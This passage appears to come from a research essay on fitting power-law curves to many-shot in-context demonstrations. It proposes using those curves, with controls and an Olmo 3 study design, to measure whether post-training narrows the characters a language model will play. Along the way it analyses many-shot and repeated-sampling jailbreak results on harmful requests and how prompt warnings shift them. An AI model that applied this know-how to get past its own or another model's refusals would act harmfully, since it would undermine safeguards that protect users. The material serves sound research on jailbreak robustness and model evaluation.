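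The models also saw different numbers of demonstrations, because Arora and colleagues filled each model's context window, about 4,000 tokens for the Gemma models and 8,000 for the Llama models. If the formula is even slightly wrong, fitting it to a longer curve will give a different exponent. Researchers can reduce this problem by using the same range of shot counts for every model, and can check for it by refitting with earlier cut-offs to see whether the parameters change. They also need to control for prompt length, given the results of Kim and colleagues.

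### Averaging over unequal questions

A fitted exponent usually describes an average over many questions and may not describe any one of them. A close analogy is repeated sampling, in which a model gets many separate attempts at a task and succeeds if at least one attempt does. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. But the negative logarithm of the success rate averaged over tasks often follows a power law in k.

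Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this with data on 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests. Each item improved exponentially, but some were so hard that attempts at them kept failing long after the rest had succeeded. They proved that the average follows a power law when the number of very hard items follows a power law too, and that the exponent depends only on how common those items are.

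The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B was an exception that supports the explanation. Its curve fell faster than any power law, and it had no group of extremely resistant requests, since every harmful request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts.

Unlike repeated attempts, demonstrations change the model's next answer. But if the NLL on each question falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, n, and the rates are gamma-distributed across questions, the average NLL also follows a bounded power law. If two models start at an NLL of 6 on every question and have the same average rate, 0.1 per demonstration, their average curves could still be 6·(1 + 0.2n)^(−0.5) and 6·(1 + 0.4n)^(−0.25). After 100 demonstrations, the first would be at 1.3 and the second at 2.4. The second model's exponent is half as large only because its rates vary more between questions.

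Post-training may well increase the differences between questions. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) measured how often slightly altered harmful requests succeeded on several small models. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a request one standard deviation harder than average was about 1.4 times less likely to succeed than an average one. In the instruction-tuned version, it was nearly 6 times less likely. Biroli adjusted the strength of the alterations separately for each model, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But if instruction tuning makes a model resist some requests far more than others, it could lower the pooled exponent without flattening any individual curve.

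Biroli also found that the exponent drifted as the number of attempts grew, and that a limited set of requests could produce an apparent switch from a power law to faster growth.

Psychologists have had the same problem with human learning. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* describes Heathcote and colleagues' analysis of 475 people in 24 skill-learning experiments. An exponential fitted more than 80% of the individual learning curves better than a power law, but a power law fitted the averaged curves better. Individual curves need not be simple exponentials either. Donner and Hardy (2015) studied 25,280 curves from four cognitive tasks in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* and found that several power laws joined end to end fitted them better than a single one.

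The remedy is to fit each question separately, or to fit the whole distribution of questions, and then compare the distributions between models. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the distribution in tests on synthetic data and estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the usual error. Yes/no personality questions suit this approach because the model's probabilities give a precise score for every question, and researchers can repeat each question with many sets of demonstrations.

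### The same model with a different prompt

Even a perfectly measured curve depends on both the model and the prompt. Warnings in the prompt cut Claude 2.0's share of harmful answers from 61% to 2% at 205 demonstrations without changing the model's weights, the parameters set by training. Anil and colleagues also tested shorter prompts, with as few as 8 demonstrations, and the warnings kept the share low at every length.

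The paper's main text says that all the test questions were about deceptive content, while the appendix says they came from every category. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is close to the 59% average of the four categories at 205 demonstrations and well below the 73% for deception.

A few sentences of warning shifted the model's log-odds by about 4.3, enough to offset the shift of about 3.9 from increasing the demonstrations from 8 to 64 on the deceptive requests. The researchers plotted only success rates for this test, so we can't tell whether the warnings raised the intercept, flattened the slope or did both.

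Bigelow and colleagues showed that activation steering also shifts the curve without changing the weights. A difference in intercept between two models therefore doesn't show that training changed the character's prior, unless both models had the same surrounding text. This is hard to guarantee for commercial models if the developer adds instructions that outsiders can't see.

With open models, researchers can remove the system prompt or use the same one for every checkpoint. They can also repeat the measurement with several harmless variations of the instructions. If those variations move the intercept by 2 and instruction tuning moves it by 3, most of the apparent effect of training could come from the choice of prompt.

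## Using the curves to measure the range of characters a model will play

A developer may want to know whether a round of post-training has left a model willing to play fewer characters. Curves for many characters, fitted before and after the training, might show this. The proposal is to choose a varied set of characters, measure the log-odds of each character's answers after different numbers of demonstrations at every checkpoint, and fit

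log-odds = b + γ·n^s

to each character separately. Changes in b, γ, s and the crossover count N* from one checkpoint to the next would then show whether the range had narrowed.

No published study appears to have done all of this, though several have done parts of it. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) came closest in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They listed a character's statements in the system prompt as principles to follow, asked yes/no questions, and plotted how far the answers moved as the list grew. They covered 32 traits in both directions, such as agreeable and disagreeable, and allowed for each model's starting point. But all six of their models were already post-trained, and the statements were instructions rather than demonstrations. Their index also measures shifts in probability rather than log-odds, so a move from 50% to 59% counts about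 the same as one from 90% to 99%, which is much larger in log-odds.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) follows a character across pretraining checkpoints using questions about Oppenheimer, but always after 100 demonstrations, so it gives one point per checkpoint and no curve. Arora and colleagues fitted curves for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, but only for that one pair and three personality tests.

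### What training should do to the numbers

A standard idealisation of RLHF predicts b. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) write the best possible policy as the starting model's probabilities multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled, where r is the reward for an answer. A larger β means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. On a yes/no question, if the character's answer earns Δ less reward than the default answer, its log-odds fall by exactly βΔ.

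If Δ does not depend on the number of demonstrations, training lowers the whole curve by a constant, so b falls while γ and s stay the same. But raters might accept a rude answer more readily when the conversation is plainly a role-play. The reward gap would then shrink as demonstrations were added, and the fitted curve would rise faster after training than before. If raters instead penalized bad answers more after a long run of them, the curve would rise more slowly. Real training stops short of this ideal and seldom includes long runs of demonstrations, so the prediction is a baseline to compare with the data.

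### Two models with the same crossover

N* is the easiest of these numbers to explain, but you can't tell from it what changed. In an invented example, two models both have s = 0.5. One has b = −8 and γ = 1, and the other has b = −4 and γ = 0.5. Since N* = (−b/γ)^(1/s), both cross over at 8², or 64, demonstrations. The table gives the probability of the character's answer.

| Demonstrations | b = −8, γ = 1 | b = −4, γ = 0.5 |
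| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 36 | 12% | 27% |
| 64 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 88% | 73% |
| 256 | 99.97% | 98% |

The model with b = −8 has a suppressed character but responds strongly to each demonstration. The model with b = −4 starts much closer to the character but responds weakly to each demonstration. Only the low starting point, not the weak response, suggests that training acted against this character.

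Even this reading needs a check, because the slow model might just be a less confident version of the other one. Its log-odds are exactly half the other model's at every count, as if someone had doubled its temperature. Two models that share both s and N* always have log-odds in a constant ratio, because b/γ must then be equal too. If the slow model's log-odds are also half as large on harmless questions, the curves show no difference in how the models treat the character.

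How far the crossover moves also depends on the growth exponent. A model with b = −8, γ = 2 and s = 1/3 also crosses over at 64 demonstrations. If further training lowered b to −12, its crossover would move to 216, compared with 144 for the suppressed model in the table.

Fitting all the numbers therefore helps, but getting from curves to a range of characters takes four more assumptions:

- The chosen characters represent the range.
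- The changes concern character, and not skill at learning from prompts in general.
- A model that resists more characters has a narrower range.
- A model that answers as a character has left its default character behind.

### Do the chosen characters represent the range?

Most published curves are for models playing psychopaths, narcissists and assistants that comply with harmful requests. Safety training targets these characters, so a measure of range based on them would mostly reflect how well that training worked. A model could appear to have an extremely narrow range even if it would play any harmless character on request.

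Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, found that chat models play some kinds of character much better than others. They gave the models descriptions of 800 fictional characters, told the models to perform as expert actors, and had other language models deduct points for lapses. The average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Most of the decline is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so a set of characters divided only into harmless people and villains would not show where it happens. However, Yi and colleagues tested no base models, and villains may simply be harder to write.

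Harmless characters can also be hard to play. According to *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026), post-trained models can't reliably play a six-year-old or a struggling student, because their training pulls them back towards articulate, knowledgeable answers.

Researchers can fix this by testing a broader set of characters and reporting results separately for each group. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) offer a starting point in *The Assistant Axis*. With Claude's help, they listed 275 roles, from gamer to oracle, and recorded three models' activations while the models played them. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions in these activations accounted for 70% of the variation between roles, so a few dozen well-chosen characters might cover much of that variation. The main direction runs from consultants and reviewers, who resemble the default assistant, to ghosts and bards. Researchers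 could choose characters at regular intervals along it.

Developers presumably don't train models specifically against playing obscure characters, such as an Athenian chronicler. So if training moves the chronicler's curve as far as the psychopath's, it has probably strengthened the default character in general. But the model must be able to recognise the chronicler from the demonstrations, or the curve will measure its knowledge of history instead.

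Nobody has a complete list of possible characters, so no set of them can be a random sample. The measure can therefore only describe the range relative to a stated set. The measure is still useful if a different set, chosen in the same way, gives the same ranking of checkpoints.

### Is the change about character or about learning?

If γ falls for every character after post-training, the model might be more likely to stay in its default character, or it might have become worse at learning anything from examples.

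*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks where the examples define what to produce, such as one person's survey answers. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and ability, run in the same way, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 and raised it in 8. Instruction-tuned models can evidently still use examples to draw on existing knowledge and abilities, but they have more trouble when the examples call for something other than their usual answer.

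The proposed correction subtracts the change on harmless tasks, and these results show that the choice of task matters. Trivia questions would be a poor control because performance on them hardly suffers, so the correction would attribute nearly the whole decline to character. A better control requires the model to override a habit without involving anyone's personality. The sentiment test with scrambled labels that Bigelow and colleagues used does this, as do similar tests in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, such as one that swaps the labels for joy and sadness.

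For γ, it makes sense to subtract logarithms, which is the same as dividing ratios. Suppose γ falls from 1.0 to 0.6 for the character who is bored by music, and from 0.5 to 0.4 on the swapped-label control. The character's γ is then 60% of its old value and the control's is 80%. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so the character's γ has fallen by about a quarter for reasons that don't affect the control. The division also cancels any change in confidence that affects both tasks equally.

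Instruction tuning can change a model's confidence a great deal. On one set of individual survey answers, Gemma's average NLL rose from 1.50 to 4.10 after instruction tuning, while its accuracy fell only from 42.1% to 40.4%, so most of the rise in NLL probably reflects misplaced confidence. Researchers should correct b for confidence but not subtract the control's value from it, since attachment to the usual meaning of "joy" has no obvious relation to attachment to the assistant.

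The subtraction can also remove too much. If post-training makes a model reluctant to depart from any habit, that reluctance will affect the swapped-label test too, and subtracting its result will hide a real cause of narrowing. Studies should therefore report both the raw and the corrected numbers.

### Does resistance mean a narrower range?

A model may be able to identify how a character would answer but refuse to answer that way. To test for this, Dierking and colleagues trained models towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism over collectivism, and at each checkpoint told them to answer from one side or the other. A separate prompt with almost the same wording asked which of two answers expressed that side. A model that identifies the answer but doesn't give it is refusing, rather than failing to recognise the answer.

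As training went on, the models became less likely to follow instructions to take the other side. In most of these failures, they also failed to identify the right answer, and refusals explained only a small share. This seems to suggest that the resistance reflects a real loss of knowledge. But when the researchers fine-tuned the fully trained Llama models on the identification questions alone, scores for both identifying the answer and following the instructions rose from near zero to over 90% after a small number of updates, and the models mostly kept their trained default. The knowledge was probably still there, since it returned so quickly. However, the two kinds of prompt were so similar that practice on one may have directly improved performance on the other.

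The answer format also matters. At some checkpoints, models that no longer chose the other side's option could still argue for that side in their own words, though this ability also declined with more training. A curve based on yes/no answers could therefore suggest that a character is gone when the model can still play it in free conversation.

The measure is still usable despite this objection, but it needs two extra tests. After the same demonstrations, researchers can ask the model in the third person which answer this speaker would give. They can also drop the demonstrations and ask the model directly to answer as someone who is bored by music. If one sentence brings out the character and 100 demonstrations don't, the obstacle is the demonstrations rather than the character. Ackerman and Panickssery's fine-tuned Llama, in which long runs of misbehaviour triggered refusals, might be such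 a case.

If the model recognises the character and refuses to play it under both methods, the refusals reduce the range of characters the model will play, but not the range it could play.

### Has the default character gone?

Past N*, the model favours the character's answers, but the assistant may still be present, playing the character. The truth-probe results discussed earlier are consistent with that.

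Lu and colleagues found many cases in which a model only partly took on a role. They chose 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer and debugger, because models typically took them on without giving up their identity as an AI. When Qwen 3 32B had a system prompt saying it was an economist and a user asked where it came from, it named the company that had developed it. After the researchers steered its activations away from the assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The two versions might have given the same answers to yes/no questions about economics.

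A model may also drop a character when the topic of conversation changes. In long simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message predicted between 53% and 77% of the variation in how assistant-like the next answer was. Models stayed close to their default character on coding questions and other well-defined tasks. A model that has switched characters while answering questions about music might return to its default when the user next asks for help with a spreadsheet.

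Researchers should claim only that the curves measure how many demonstrations it takes to change a model's answers, which is worth knowing whichever character is really speaking. To support a stronger claim, they could sort the model's free answers at N* and at twice N* into the three categories that Lu and colleagues used: fully in the role, partly in the role but still identifying as an AI, and not in the role. They could then make an ordinary request to see whether the model returns to the assistant character.

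Comparisons with a base model are still difficult, because a base model has no trained assistant to play the other characters. In Gemma 2 27B, the main directions that separate roles were nearly identical in the base and instruction-tuned versions. But Lu and colleagues got the base model's activations by feeding it text that the tuned version had written. The result therefore suggests that both versions represent the characters similarly when reading, but it doesn't show which characters the base model would play.

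### A general rise or a wider spread

Post-training could raise N* by about the same amount for every character, or by far more for some than for others. The table below gives crossover counts for an invented example with γ = 1 and s = 0.5 throughout. Uniform training lowers b by 4 for every character. Selective training also lowers b by 4 on average, but by 0 for the tutor, 3 for the bored character, 4 for the pirate and 9 for the con artist.

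| Character | Before | After uniform training | After selective training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patient tutor | 4 | 36 | 4 |
| Bored by music | 16 | 64 | 49 |
| Pirate | 25 | 81 | 81 |
| Con artist | 36 | 100 | 225 |

After uniform training, the model has a stronger default and needs more demonstrations to play every character, but the characters are about as easy to bring out relative to one another as before. After selective training, the model needs no more demonstrations than before to play the tutor, but far more to play the con artist. Only selective training narrows the model's range, because the model now favours a smaller group of characters over the rest.

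The spread of b shows the difference more reliably than the spread of N*. Uniform training leaves the gaps between the b values unchanged, but it reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest crossover from 9 to under 3. A general fall in s increases that ratio. If two characters have −b/γ equal to 2 and 8, their crossovers are 4 and 64 when s is 0.5, and about 6 and 181 when s is 0.4. The ratio doubles although training has singled out neither character. So the evidence for narrowing should be a wider spread of b, corrected for confidence, in which the least likely characters have become harder to bring out. If the spread widens only because tutors have become easier to bring out, the model's range has not narrowed.

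A very strong default can still put every character out of reach in practice, no matter how evenly the training treated them. Researchers should therefore also report how many characters cross over within a fixed limit, such as 128 demonstrations. Here, all four characters cross over within that limit after uniform training, and three do after selective training.

### A study on Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B suits a first test because its developers released checkpoints from the stages of several training lines. Karouzos and colleagues used 13 of these checkpoints, and eight would be enough here: the base model, three stages of Think (the reasoning line), three stages of Instruct, and the general version of RL-Zero, which skips SFT and DPO. Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the model it produced needs to be compared with that checkpoint as well as with the base model.

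The study could use 50 characters, ten from each of five groups: roles close to the assistant, people with unusual but harmless tastes, characters far from the assistant such as ghosts and small children, egoists and villains, and obscure historical figures. Each character would need several hundred yes/no statements, with equal numbers of Yes and No answers. Researchers would build 100 random sequences per character, each with 128 demonstrations followed by one more question. One run over a sequence gives the log-odds at every count from 0 to 128. Using both a chat format and plain labels would bring the total to 80,000 runs. At about 50 tokens per exchange, the runs would use roughly 500 million tokens and take perhaps a day on one data-centre GPU.

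The base model may have no firm preference between Yes and No before the demonstrations, so b could be close to zero and N* may mean little. Comparisons with the base model should therefore rely on b and γ. The Think models can run with an empty reasoning trace, but this changes how they behave. In Karouzos and colleagues' tests, an empty trace lowered accuracy by 32% on one set of programming problems, although it did not bring back the lost diversity. A smaller set of sampled runs with full reasoning would show whether the same characters remain hard to bring out.

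The controls would be the swapped-label tasks, a confidence check on harmless questions, and prompts of equal length in which neutral exchanges replace some of the demonstrations. Given the fitting problems already described, the team should fit more than one law and resample whole sequences to compute the error bars. They should also fit each curve on counts up to 32 and use it to predict the results at higher counts.

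The study also needs models whose range is known in advance. Researchers could make a model with a narrow range by training Olmo's Instruct SFT checkpoint towards one side of a value dimension, as Dierking and colleagues did with other models. For a broad range, they could use Sorensen and colleagues' method, which fine-tunes a base model on many collections of examples from different people and sources. On new multiple-choice tasks, models trained this way had a lower NLL than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons.

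Existing measurements on Olmo 3 conflict on which training stage should narrow the range. By Karouzos and colleagues' measure of diversity, Think lost the most at SFT and only 4 more points at DPO, while Instruct lost 23 points at DPO. Think then regained only 4 points in reinforcement learning. *AntiPaSTO* (2026) measures how well a method for steering a model's activations works at each stage. Its score for Think went from 4.2 after SFT to 1.2 after DPO and 6.4 after reinforcement learning, while its score for Instruct went from 1.8 to 0.6 to 0.3. These effects are small and don't involve demonstrations. But if the final Think model is easier to move than the SFT version, the difference should appear in its curves.

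The table lists the results that would count against the measure.

| Check | Result that would count against the measure |
| --- | --- |
| Models made narrow or broad on purpose | The narrow model shows no wider a spread of b than the checkpoint it came from, or the broad model looks narrower than Instruct |
| Two random halves of the character set | The halves rank the checkpoints differently |
| Swapped-label tasks | The correction removes nearly all of the change in γ |
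| Harmless rewording of the prompt | Rewording moves b as much as a stage of training does |
| Predictions from the first 32 demonstrations | Most predicted crossovers between 32 and 128 are wrong by more than a factor of two |
| Free answers | Characters with a low N* appear no more often than those with a high one |

The result for the swapped labels would be the least damaging, because the spread of b could still be informative. Failing the test on deliberately narrowed models would rule the measure out, since a measure that misses narrowing researchers introduced can't be trusted to find it elsewhere. The free answers may be the hardest check to pass, because Dierking and colleagues' models could still argue for views they no longer selected. A character whose answer the model never chooses on yes/no questions might likewise still be clear in a paragraph it writes.
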